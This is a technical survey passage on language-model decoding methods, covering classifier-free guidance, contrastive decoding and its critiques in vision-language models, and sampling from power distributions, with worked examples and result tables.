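- *DoubtLess* (2026) shortens the reasoning of a large model. A second model runs with a "brief" and a "verbose" prompt, and the difference between its logits is added to the large model's, but only for tokens in the large model's top-p set. The tokens that end the reasoning keep the large model's own logits.

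*Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) states that classifier-free guidance is not widely used for generating text with language models. The paper instead uses the guidance signal during reinforcement learning.

### What guided image generators sample

In diffusion models, guidance does not draw from the tilted distribution, p(w)^(1−γ) · p(w|c)^γ, even if the networks are perfect, although one might expect this from the exponents.

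At each noise level, a diffusion model's network estimates the score, the direction in which the log-probability of the noisy image rises fastest. Guidance adds the scores with and without the prompt, weighted by γ and 1−γ, which gives the score of a tilted distribution of noisy images. Tilting the distribution of clean images and then adding noise gives a different distribution, so the denoising steps do not lead to the tilted distribution of clean images.

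Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, prove this and give a simple example. Suppose two classes of image never overlap. Every clean image in the first class then has probability 1 of belonging to that class, so the likelihood p(c|x) is constant over the class. The tilted distribution is therefore the same at every γ ≥ 1, but as γ grows, the guided samples pile up at the edge of the class farthest from the other class.

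This happens because noise makes the classes overlap during generation, so the likelihood depends on position and guidance pushes the sample away from the other class. Once the noise is gone, the likelihood is flat again, and nothing undoes the push. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that any error in the estimated scores, however small, can push samples outside the data entirely if γ is large enough. The sample's path swings out beyond the data before it returns, and the estimates are least reliable there. They suggest using the largest γ that avoids this swing.

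*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) shows that guidance gives different results with two common diffusion samplers, DDPM and DDIM, and that neither samples from the tilted distribution. In the limit of very small steps, guidance with DDPM is equivalent to alternating between removing noise according to the prompted model and moving the sample towards a sharpened distribution at the current noise level.

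Strong guidance is known to reduce variety in image models. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derive an exact formula for the case where the prompted distribution is a mixture of Gaussians equally far from a centre and the unprompted distribution is a single Gaussian at that centre. Guidance moves each Gaussian in the mixture γ times as far from the centre and pulls samples towards the image the sampler produces when it starts from zero noise. This pull has a limit that does not depend on γ, so the samples do not collapse completely.

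They tested this on FLUX-Klein-9B, an image generator, using prompts whose images split almost evenly between two types, such as a subject facing left or right. As γ rose, the type that matched the zero-noise image became more common, but some variety remained even at high γ. The formula assumes that the unprompted model is a crude approximation, an assumption they consider realistic for current image models.

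### What carries over to text

He, Rojas and Tao (2025), in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, study a case closer to language. Masked diffusion models generate text by starting with every position hidden and revealing tokens one at a time, in any order. For a response of one token, He and colleagues prove that guidance draws from exactly the tilted distribution. For two tokens x_1 and x_2 it doesn't, and their formula can be written with the continuation normaliser F from the section on whole-response mixtures:

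q(x_1, x_2) ∝ p_γ(x_1, x_2) · ( 1/F(x_1) + 1/F′(x_2) )

Here F(x_1) sums over the possible second tokens, and F′(x_2) over the possible first tokens. An ordinary language model, which always writes x_1 first, gives p_γ(x_1, x_2)/F(x_1) up to a constant. The masked model gives a linear mixture of the distributions from the two writing orders, each of which has an error from normalising one token at a time.

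The example with two separate classes therefore has a counterpart in text. Suppose a model receives one of two equally likely prompts. Under the first it writes "The cat" or "My cat" with probability ½ each. Under the second it writes "The dog" 90% of the time and "My dog" 10% of the time. Each complete response can occur under only one prompt, so the tilted distribution under the first prompt stays at ½ and ½ for every γ ≥ 1. But "My" is more likely under the first prompt than under the second, so token-by-token guidance raises its probability. Under the first prompt, the guided model starts with "My" 70% of the time at γ = 2 and 97% of the time at γ = 5, even though "My cat" is no stronger evidence for that prompt than "The cat".

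He et al. find that as γ grows, guidance in masked models removes all probability from responses that other prompts could also produce. In an ordinary language model, the probability at each step instead concentrates on the token with the highest ratio p(v|c)/p(v), however unlikely that token is. Sanchez et al. listed the tokens that guidance raises most after the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France". Most were sensible, such as "dragon" and "Cathedral", but at one step the top two were the word fragments "ukong" and "skelet".

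Other parts of the diffusion theory do not apply to text. A language model has no noise levels and its tokens have no spatial arrangement, so there is no sampling path that could leave the data and no edge of the data to move towards. It also normalises each step exactly, with one sum over the N tokens in the vocabulary, whereas *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that normalising over a sequence of length L could take N^L terms. Masked diffusion models don't always normalise their steps. In the version that He and colleagues analyse, strong guidance makes tokens appear so abruptly that a sampler with a limited number of steps becomes inaccurate. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) finds that normalising improves results at every guidance strength it tests.

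Diffusion language models also need a way to drop the prompt for classifier-free guidance. One method replaces the prompt with mask tokens and runs the model a second time. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this second run by applying guidance to the model's internal features.

### Which model counts as the base

The guided distribution can be written in two ways:

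p_γ(w) ∝ p(w) · [ p(w|c)/p(w) ]^γ

p_γ(w) ∝ p(w|c) · [ p(w|c)/p(w) ]^(γ−1)

The guided distribution is the unprompted model tilted with strength γ, or equivalently the prompted model tilted with strength γ − 1. The second form matches steering with the prompted model as expert and the unprompted one as anti-expert. By the KL curve from earlier, the exact mixture never gets closer to the unprompted model as γ rises from 0, while its divergence from the prompted model is zero at γ = 1 and grows as γ moves away from 1 in either direction. In the example with the flat unprompted distribution, the guided distribution at γ = 1.5 is 0.42 nats from the unprompted model and 0.03 nats from the prompted one.

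Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, use the unprompted distribution as the base for image models. They want samples that fit the prompt but stay close to the data as a whole, so they reward log p(c|x) and penalise KL divergence from p(x). The tilted distribution is the optimum of this objective, and no other distribution that fits the prompt equally well is closer to the unprompted model. In their example with two overlapping bell curves, actual guidance moved farther from the unprompted distribution than the optimum did for the same fit. At γ = 5, the samples formed clusters that were too narrow and lay partly in regions where the original data are rare. They therefore vary γ during generation to get closer to the optimum.

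For a chatbot, the prompted model is the more natural base, because it is what users would get without guidance. Methods that add a plausibility threshold or a top-k or top-p filter also treat it as the base, since they exclude tokens that have low probability under the prompted model. Such a filter limits which tokens can appear but not how far guidance shifts probability among the remaining tokens. If every token of a 200-token response resembled the flat example, the total divergence from the prompted model would be about 7 nats at γ = 1.5 and 20 nats at γ = 2.

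The unprompted model matters more when the prompt is untrustworthy, because guidance amplifies malicious instructions in the prompt c along with legitimate ones. Sanchez and colleagues did not test guidance against prompts that try to override a model's safety training.

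## Contrastive decoding with a strong and a weak model

Contrastive decoding divides a large model's probabilities by those of a smaller model that receives the same text, whereas classifier-free guidance gets its second distribution by removing the prompt. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) observed in *Contrastive Decoding* that the typical faults of large language models, such as repetition, are even more common in small ones. Text that is much more likely under the large model than under the small one should therefore be good.

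Let s be the strong model (Li and colleagues call it the expert) and w the weak one (the amateur). The score of a token v is

score(v) = log s(v) − log w(v) if s(v) ≥ α · max s, and −∞ otherwise

Here max s is the probability of the strong model's most likely token. The condition is called the plausibility mask, and Li and colleagues set α to 0.1. Beam search, which extends several high-scoring texts in parallel, then looks for the continuation with the highest total score.

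In a test on Wikipedia passages, repetitive text had the highest average log-probability per token under the strong model, −0.79, compared with −3.20 for the human-written passages. The difference between the two models' log-probabilities was instead larger for human text, at 0.62, than for repetitive text, at 0.21.

### A total exponent of zero

Exponentiating the score gives s(v)/w(v), whose exponents, 1 and −1, sum to 0. Where the two models agree, every token has a ratio of 1, so the score doesn't distinguish the strong model's most likely token from one to which it assigns almost no probability. The normalised ratio is the distribution that maximises the average of log(s/w) plus its own entropy, and this objective has no term that rewards staying close to the strong model.

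The two exponents can have a negative sum. Li and colleagues divide the weak model's logits by a temperature τ, which changes its exponent to −1/τ. They used τ = 1 for the OPT models and 0.5 for GPT-2, so the GPT-2 exponents were 1 and −2. With those exponents, if both models assign the same probabilities, the score is highest for the least likely token that passes the mask.

### What the mask prevents

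Suppose the strong model gives three tokens probabilities (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and the weak model gives them (0.60, 0.3999, 0.0001). The models give the first two tokens nearly the same probabilities, and both give the third a low probability. But the ratios of strong to weak probabilities are 1, 0.975 and 100, so after normalisation the third token has a probability of 98%.

A mask with α = 0.1 removes every token with a probability below 0.06 under the strong model, including the third. This prevents the worst error, but the other two tokens end up at 51% and 49%, so the mask does not restore the strong model's preference for the first over the second.

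| Distribution | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | KL from strong model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Weak model | 0.600 | 0.400 | <0.001 | – |
| Ratio s/w, no mask | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.981 | 4.42 |
| Ratio s/w, mask at 0.1 | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0 | 0.03 |
| s · (s/w)^0.5, no mask | 0.553 | 0.355 | 0.092 | 0.13 |
| s · (s/w)^0.5, mask at 0.1 | 0.609 | 0.391 | 0 | 0.01 |
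| s · (s/w), no mask | 0.303 | 0.192 | 0.505 | 1.64 |

Li and colleagues report a context where "1961" was the correct continuation but the token "NetMessage" had the highest score, 10.6. Its probability was 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the strong model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the weak one.

The mask also stops the contrast from overturning easy decisions. After "unic", both models give the ending "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is almost zero and many bad tokens score higher. But every other token has a probability of at most about 0.01 under the strong model, far below the threshold of 0.099, so "orn" is the only candidate left. At α = 0.1, any token with a probability above 0.91 under the strong model is the only candidate, so the contrast has no influence.

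### The later form

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the score to

(1+δ) log s(v) − δ log w(v)

The resulting distribution is proportional to s(v) · (s(v)/w(v))^δ. Its exponents sum to 1, so it equals the strong model when the two models agree. It also equals the strong model when δ is 0. By the KL-penalty result, it maximises the average of log(s/w) minus 1/δ times its KL divergence from the strong model. This penalty replaces the entropy term, so the later form stays closer to the strong model at moderate δ. In the table, the rare token gets 9% at δ = 0.5, even without a mask.

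This protection weakens quickly as δ grows, and the rare token's probability reaches 50% at δ = 1 and 99% at δ = 2. As δ goes to infinity, all the probability goes to the token with the highest ratio, which is the token the original rule selects. O'Brien and Lewis therefore kept the mask. They point out that their formula is the expert and anti-expert rule with the strong model as both the base model and the expert.

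### The original experiments

Li and colleagues generated 256-token continuations from the first 32 words of news articles, Wikipedia pages and stories. They paired OPT-13B with OPT-125M, and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) with GPT-2 small. Human raters judged the results more coherent than those of nucleus (top-p) sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse, and more fluent 1.4 times as often as the reverse.

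The ablations changed one part of the method at a time and were scored with MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text (1 is best). The full method scored 0.92 on Wikipedia prompts with GPT-2 XL.

- **No mask:** MAUVE fell to 0.01, and perplexity rose from about 18 to 200,000.
- **Size of the weak model:** within the GPT-2 family, the largest strong model with the smallest weak model worked best. A weak model larger than the strong one gave worse text.
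- **Identical models:** using one model in both roles gave highly repetitive text.
- **An n-gram model:** with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, as the weak model, MAUVE was 0.73. Li and colleagues explain that such a model makes too many mistakes that the strong model does not share.
- **Temperature:** a high τ flattens the weak model's distribution, and the text becomes repetitive again, because maximising s(v) divided by a constant is ordinary search for the most likely text.

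They also found that, in summarisation, using a small fine-tuned model as the weak model gave worse summaries than using a uniform distribution. This is probably because the small model's most likely summaries are already good and the ratio penalises them.

### Reasoning tasks in 2023

O'Brien and Lewis used LLaMA-65B as the strong model and a 1.5-billion-parameter LLaMA as the weak one, with α = 0.1. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 57.7% at δ = 0.25 and 56.8% at δ = 0.5, but fell to 44.6% at δ = 1. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 88.0% at δ = 1. At the time, the best score on each test put LLaMA-65B ahead of GPT-3.5.

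The method did not improve accuracy on every task. Accuracy fell slightly on the harder MATH problems, from 10.6% to 10.3%, and on the factual questions of TriviaQA, from 72.2% to 69.9%. Without worked reasoning in the prompt, the method gave no consistent improvement on GSM8K.

The choice of weak model mattered as much as δ. Using a fully trained 7B model as the weak model lowered GSM8K accuracy to 49.9%, while using a checkpoint from a tenth of the way through its training raised accuracy to 57.0%. O'Brien and Lewis conclude that the contrast amplifies what a model learns late in training.

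### A hypothetical larger model

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, explain these patterns as extrapolation. They assume that each token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size. Subtracting 1/T of the weak model's logits, with T above 1, then gives (1 − 1/T) times the logits of a hypothetical model of size

( S_strong^T / S_weak )^(1/(T−1))

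For a strong model with 6.9 billion parameters, a weak one with 70 million and T = 2, the hypothetical model has about 680 billion parameters, and its distribution is raised to the power ½. The theory also suggests that a smaller weak model helps because the two points that define the line through the models' logits are then farther apart.

The extrapolation fails when moving from the weak model towards the strong one doesn't lead to better answers. Chang and colleagues call one such failure "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a question point to bees. Both models give that answer a high probability, but the strong model gives "invertebrates" more probability than the weak model does. Suppose the strong model gives the two answers 0.5 and 0.2 and the weak model gives them 0.6 and 0.02. Both answers pass a mask at 0.1. At δ = 0.5 their weights before normalisation are 0.46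 and 0.63, so "invertebrates" gets the higher weight although it is less suitable. A stricter mask would remove it, but would also remove much of the variety in the text.

Their alternative, asymptotic probability decoding, fine-tunes the weak model so that the mixture matches the probabilities they extrapolate from several model sizes. With Pythia 6.9B as the strong model, it predicted the answers in CommonsenseQA and LAMBADA at least as well as Pythia 12B.

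### Comparison with contrastive search

*An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compared the original contrastive decoding method with contrastive search. Contrastive search selects, from a single model's top k tokens, one that has a high probability and whose internal representation does not closely resemble that of any earlier token. Unlike contrastive decoding, it does not divide one model's probabilities by another's.

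Four native speakers compared pairs of texts that GPT-2 XL generated for 150 prompts. Across the three kinds of text, they preferred contrastive search in 65% to 69% of comparisons and contrastive decoding in 30% to 33%. But contrastive decoding had better MAUVE scores, 0.91 to 0.93 compared with 0.78 to 0.85 for contrastive search.

Su and Xu conclude that MAUVE does not reflect human preferences. This weakens the evidence from Li and colleagues' ablations, which relied mostly on automatic scores, although the drop from 0.92 to 0.01 when the mask is removed is too large to dismiss. Su and Xu's conclusion doesn't affect the human evaluations in which Li and colleagues compared contrastive decoding with sampling.

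### Do the gains come from the contrast?

The strongest criticism concerns models that answer questions about images. In visual contrastive decoding (VCD), the weak distribution comes from the same model given a noisy copy of the image. The contrast is meant to reduce hallucinated objects, which the model mentions but the image does not contain. The usual test is POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image, where "yes" is correct half the time.

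Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, attribute the improvements on POPE to two side effects, one of which is a shift towards "yes". With a noisy image, LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly answers "no", so dividing by that distribution raises the odds of "yes" whether or not the object is there. On one set of questions, VCD raised the share of "yes" answers from 39% to 46% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another, where the model already said "yes" too often, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Simply changing the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close gave 89.6% accuracy on the first set.

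The mask causes the other side effect. If the model gives "no" 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, a mask at 0.1 removes "yes", and sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. In Yin and colleagues' results, averaged over three models and three sets of questions, the mask alone raised accuracy over ordinary sampling by 1.4 points, and VCD with the mask raised it by 2.0. This supports the claim that the mask alone explains most of the gain, but not their claim that it explains nearly all of it.

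Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the criticism to image captions in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention an object absent from the image, measured on 500 images. Self-introspective decoding (SID) builds its weak distribution by keeping only the parts of the image that receive the least attention.

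| Decoding method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD with mask | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID with mask | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Mask alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Adding the contrast to the mask made captions worse in five of the six cases, and greedy decoding was best throughout. On LLaVA, replacing the contrast with random noise worked as well as SID and better than VCD.

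Bendre and colleagues also measured how VCD changed the log-odds of "yes" on POPE questions that LLaVA had answered "yes". The average increase was 3.60 when the object was present and 3.32 when it was absent, so the shift hardly depended on whether the object was there. They also count a hallucinated word as amplified if its logit is higher with the real image than with the altered one. This argument is less convincing, because only the differences between tokens' logits affect the probabilities.

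*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures those differences, and its results are a partial reply. The experiment asks a model which of five objects is in an image, then compares how much the contrast raises the correct object's logit with how much it raises the others, before any mask is applied. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,000 images. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) gets its weak distribution by adding a misleading instruction, and AvisC does so by manipulating the model's internal representation of the image.

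| Method | Contrast favours the correct object (% of questions) | Accuracy, δ = 1 (%) | Accuracy, δ = 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| VCD | 41.6 | 69.2 | 63.3 |
| ICD | 93.6 | 77.5 | 83.2 |
| SID | 74.7 | 81.5 | 77.2 |
| AvisC | 98.3 | 83.1 | 87.2 |

SID and AvisC beat plain decoding in all eight combinations of model and question format, but VCD never did. A larger δ multiplies the contrast without changing its direction, so it helps methods whose direction is nearly always right and hurts the others. Chen and colleagues confirm the criticism of VCD but show that a better weak distribution can carry real information. However, choosing among five listed objects is easier than writing a caption, and they did not show that the advantage carries over to captioning.

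The criticism of the mask applies less to the 2023 reasoning results. O'Brien and Lewis mostly compared their method with greedy decoding, which the mask alone does not change because it never removes the most likely token. When they took a majority vote over sampled answers, the mask alone did not help, but the full method raised GSM8K accuracy from 68.0% to 74.0% with 20 answers.

### Use in 2026

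Researchers still use the method, generally in the later form. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) combines it with the mask to make text less toxic. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026) treats the mask as optional and speeds up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the larger computation checks them together. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) compares ways to build the weak distribution for models that process sound. One of these methods applies the contrast only when the next-token distribution has high entropy, so confident predictions stay unchanged.

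Contrastive decoding can also generate training data. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) uses a model after instruction training as the strong model and the same model before that training as the weak one. Other models of any size or architecture can then learn from the text the mixture produces.

Bendre and colleagues recommend that researchers test new methods against greedy decoding and unstructured noise. *LoopCD* (2026) works with looped language models, which pass text through the same layers several times, and uses the last pass as the strong model and an earlier pass as the weak one. Its noise control replaces the earlier pass with a noisy copy of the last pass's internal state, to test whether the gains depend on the looping or whether any corrupted distribution would produce them.

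## Raising a model's own distribution to a power

The mixtures described so far combine several models, or a model and a reward. The simplest geometric mixture has one member. Raising a model's distribution p to an exponent α and rescaling gives the power distribution:

p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Z, where Z = Σ p(y)^α

The odds between two responses under p_α equal their odds under p, raised to the power α. When α is above 1, the ratio of any larger probability to a smaller one grows and the responses keep their ranking, so the exponent only sharpens the distribution. The table shows this for the base model b from the four-response example.

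| Exponent | A | B | C | D | Average reward | Entropy (nats) | KL from b (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.75 | 1.14 | 0 |
| α = 2 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| α = 4 | 0.879 | 0.114 | 0.007 | <0.001 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The average reward falls because the less likely responses have higher rewards in this example. The divergence from b can't exceed log 2 (0.69 nats), its value for a model that always gives response A. For long texts the limit is much higher, since even the most likely text has a tiny probability.

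### The model's own log-probability as a reward

The power distribution is also a reward-tilted policy. With a KL penalty, the optimum is proportional to b(y) exp(r(y)/β). If the reward is r(y) = log b(y), this becomes

b(y) · b(y)^(1/β) = b(y)^(1 + 1/β)

so β = 1 gives an exponent of 2, and β = 1/3 gives an exponent of 4. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, call log b a self-reward and show that the gain in true reward depends on its covariance with the self-reward. As α grows, the average of any reward R changes at the rate Cov(R, log b), measured under the power distribution. In the four-response example this covariance is −0.52 at α = 1, so the average reward starts to fall at once.

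A reward from human raters or a checking program adds outside information about which responses are good, while log b contains only what the model already has. With the rewards in the example, a tilt at β = 1 makes D almost twice as likely as A, but no positive power of b can make D more likely than A. Tilting also preserves the odds between two responses with the same reward, while sharpening shifts them toward the more likely one. If one correct solution is 10 times as likely as another, an exponent of 4 raises the odds to 10,000 to 1.

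### Sharpening tokens or whole responses

Sampling at temperature 1/α raises each next-token distribution to the power α and normalises at every step. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that this differs from sampling from the power distribution over whole responses. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, write the difference as one factor per token:

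p_α(v | c) ∝ p(v | c)^α · F(c, v), where F(c, v) = Σ_r p(r | c v)^α

F is the continuation normaliser from the section on whole-response mixtures, here with only one model. It equals 1 if the model assigns probability 1 to a single continuation after v, and it shrinks as the probability spreads over more continuations.

In an example by Ji and colleagues, a model has to compute 2 + 2. It starts with "plan" 40% of the time and then answers 4 with probability 0.95. Otherwise it starts with "guess" and answers 4 with probability 0.55. At α = 4, F is 0.81 after "plan" and 0.13 after "guess".

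| Distribution | Plan, answer 4 | Plan, answer 5 | Guess, answer 4 | Guess, answer 5 | Probability of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Temperature ¼ | 0.16 | <0.01 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Power distribution, α = 4 | 0.55 | <0.01 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

Low temperature makes guessing even more likely, because "guess" is the more likely first token. The power distribution favors planning, because the most likely response starts with it.

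### Sampling from the power distribution

Since computing F exactly is infeasible, Karan and Du use Metropolis–Hastings. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Write the next 192 tokens with the base model at temperature 1/α.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, and rewrite everything after it up to the end of the current block, again at temperature 1/α.
3. Replace the old text x with the new text x′ with probability min(1, [p(x′)/p(x)]^α · q(x|x′)/q(x′|x)), where q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x.
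4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then return to step 1 until the response ends.

At this temperature, the probabilities of the chosen tokens cancel in step 3, leaving the ratio of the token normalisers, Σ p(v|c)^α, along the new and old texts. A normaliser is close to 1 where the model is confident, so the algorithm tends to accept rewrites on which the model is more confident.

The algorithm generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du found that α = 4 worked best, though accuracy changed little above α = 2. They compared the algorithm with models trained by GRPO on the MATH dataset, which has the same kind of problems as the MATH500 test. The table gives accuracy in percent. HumanEval tests programming and GPQA tests science.

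| Model and test | Base model | Temperature ¼ | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
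| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

For the Qwen models, power sampling comes within four points of GRPO on mathematics and beats it on programming. Lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computation, accounts for roughly 60% to 80% of the gain over the base model. The comparison with GRPO is not very informative for Phi, because GRPO training barely improved its mathematics and damaged its programming. The two Qwen base models have identical scores on HumanEval and GPQA, so one model's scores were probably copied from the other's by mistake.

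Karan and Du also measured how often at least one of k answers is correct (pass@k). On MATH500, GRPO's advantage disappeared as k grew. Power sampling scored higher than GRPO for every k above 1 and converged with the base model at large k.

### Faster samplers

Ji and colleagues estimate F directly. At each decision they take the eight likeliest tokens, generate eight continuations of each, average p^(α−1) over the continuations, and correct for the bias from dividing one estimate by another. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this took 0.22 minutes per MATH500 problem, compared with 2.5 minutes for Karan and Du's algorithm. Accuracy was slightly higher on MATH500, at 75.8% against 74.8%, and for Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval it rose from 62.2% to 75.6%. A majority vote over 16 ordinary answers scored higher on MATH500, at 78.9%. Ji and colleagues warn that the method could sharpen a base model's harmful behaviour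 as readily as its reasoning.

They also measured how often answers repeated when a model answered the same question eight times. The repetition rate was 58.3% at low temperature, 62.5% with their sampler and 83.3% after GRPO. This matters for voting. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) notes that repeated answers can form a stable but wrong consensus even when a correct answer is still reachable.

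In *Power-SMC*, Azizi and colleagues (2026) use sequential Monte Carlo instead. They prove that, among proposals that don't look ahead, sampling at temperature 1/α is the only one that removes the random variation in the weights at each step. They report accuracy at least as high as that of Metropolis–Hastings and speed-ups of up to 17.6 times.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, keep Metropolis–Hastings but change where its rewrites start. Suppose a model chooses its proof strategy at token 20 of a 600-token solution. A rewrite that starts at a random token has only a 3% chance of starting early enough to change that choice, and the chance that at least one of ten rewrites will do so is 29%. Zhou and colleagues start rewrites mostly where the entropy of the next token has just jumped, and adjust the acceptance rule to keep the target distribution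 the same. In an idealised model of reasoning, they prove that the time to reach the target grows with the number of decisions instead of the number of tokens. Their sampler beat best-of-n with a comparable token budget in most settings. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) describes a similar method that also skips blocks in which the model is nearly certain.

### Do the samplers reach their target?

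Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that at practical budgets these algorithms mostly search for likely text. They ran Power-SMC with 64 partial responses at α = 4. Within 64 tokens of each resampling step, which copies the high-weight responses, only about eight responses still had appreciable weight. The final 64 responses had six distinct beginnings among them. Changing α barely affected the results, although it changes the target distribution.

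They find a similar problem in the sampler by Ji and colleagues. The probabilities of long continuations can differ by hundreds of nats, so the average that estimates F is effectively the value of the single best continuation. They also report that the Metropolis–Hastings chain gets stuck and that at high α the probability ratio dominates the acceptance rule. The latter depends on the proposal, since with Karan and Du's proposals at temperature 1/α, the probability ratio and the proposal ratio largely cancel, so neither is negligible.

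The evidence on sequential Monte Carlo is also mixed. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) measured an effective number of candidates equal to 56% of the 16 used for untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This doesn't refute the collapse that Talwar and colleagues saw, because the models and the number of candidates differ.

Talwar and colleagues then tested simpler methods. The accuracies below are in percent. Best-of-n here draws its answers at temperature ¼ and ranks them by average log-probability per token. Every 64 tokens, the version with copying keeps the four most likely of 16 partial answers and duplicates them. Power-RLOO is the team's own training method, described below.

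| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base, MATH500 | GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, MATH500 | GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 28.6 | 73.1 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| Temperature ¼ | 63.1 | 31.4 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 28.0 |
| Best-of-n | 67.2 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
| Best-of-n with copying | 70.0 | 29.7 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 45.6 | 26.5 |
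| Power-RLOO | collapsed | collapsed | 78.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 29.2 |

On MATH500, plain best-of-n recovers about half of Power-SMC's gain over low temperature for the Qwen base model and for Phi. Best-of-n with copying recovers 92% of the gain for Qwen and 80% for Phi. The version with copying still resembles sequential Monte Carlo, so the results suggest that selecting likely partial answers matters but the exact weights for α do not. On GPQA, best-of-n with copying does worse than low temperature for all three models.

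### Training towards the power distribution

A trained model can approach the target without a sampler at generation time. Talwar and colleagues trained one using the self-reward identity. They started from the base model at temperature 1/α, so training only had to teach the effect of F, and raised α from 1.5 to 4 in four stages of 200 steps each.

As the table shows, Power-RLOO gave the best scores for Qwen Instruct and weak ones for Phi, and the Qwen base model collapsed into very short answers. Talwar and colleagues write that best-of-n beats Power-RLOO on GPQA, but their results show Power-RLOO ahead for both models that trained successfully. GPQA has only 198 questions, so the 4.5-point lead for Qwen Instruct is about nine questions.

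The collapse follows from the power distribution itself. Suppose a model gives one very short reply 0.1% of the time and otherwise writes one of a million equally likely long solutions, each with a probability of about one in a million. At α = 2, the short reply has half of the probability, and at α = 4 it has more than 99.999%. The power distribution penalises long answers because they can vary in many ways. Talwar and colleagues point out that the samplers avoid this problem because they don't converge.

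Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report much better results from a different design, which they call on-policy power distillation:

1. The model in training writes 16 candidate answers at temperature ¼, in blocks of 64 tokens.
2. A frozen copy of the original model scores each block for sequential Monte Carlo. Candidates lose weight where the frozen model is uncertain.
3. The model trains on its own finished answers, in proportion to their weights under the power distribution.

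Training used GSM8K questions without the answers. At temperature ¼, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 70.1% to 78.5% on MATH500 and from 76.1% to 91.1% on GSM8K. In a separate measurement on MATH500, the original model scored 66.8% with one answer and 79.2% with a 16-candidate sampler. The trained model scored 78.4% with one answer.

Some of the gains are hard to distinguish from the effect of lowering the temperature. Training raised Qwen3-8B's MATH500 score at temperature 1 by 12.75 points, while lowering the untrained model's temperature raised it by 13.0. The result for deepseek-math-7b-rl is more informative because lowering its temperature did not help. Training raised its score from 47.1% to 51.5%, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 7.9 points for the gain.

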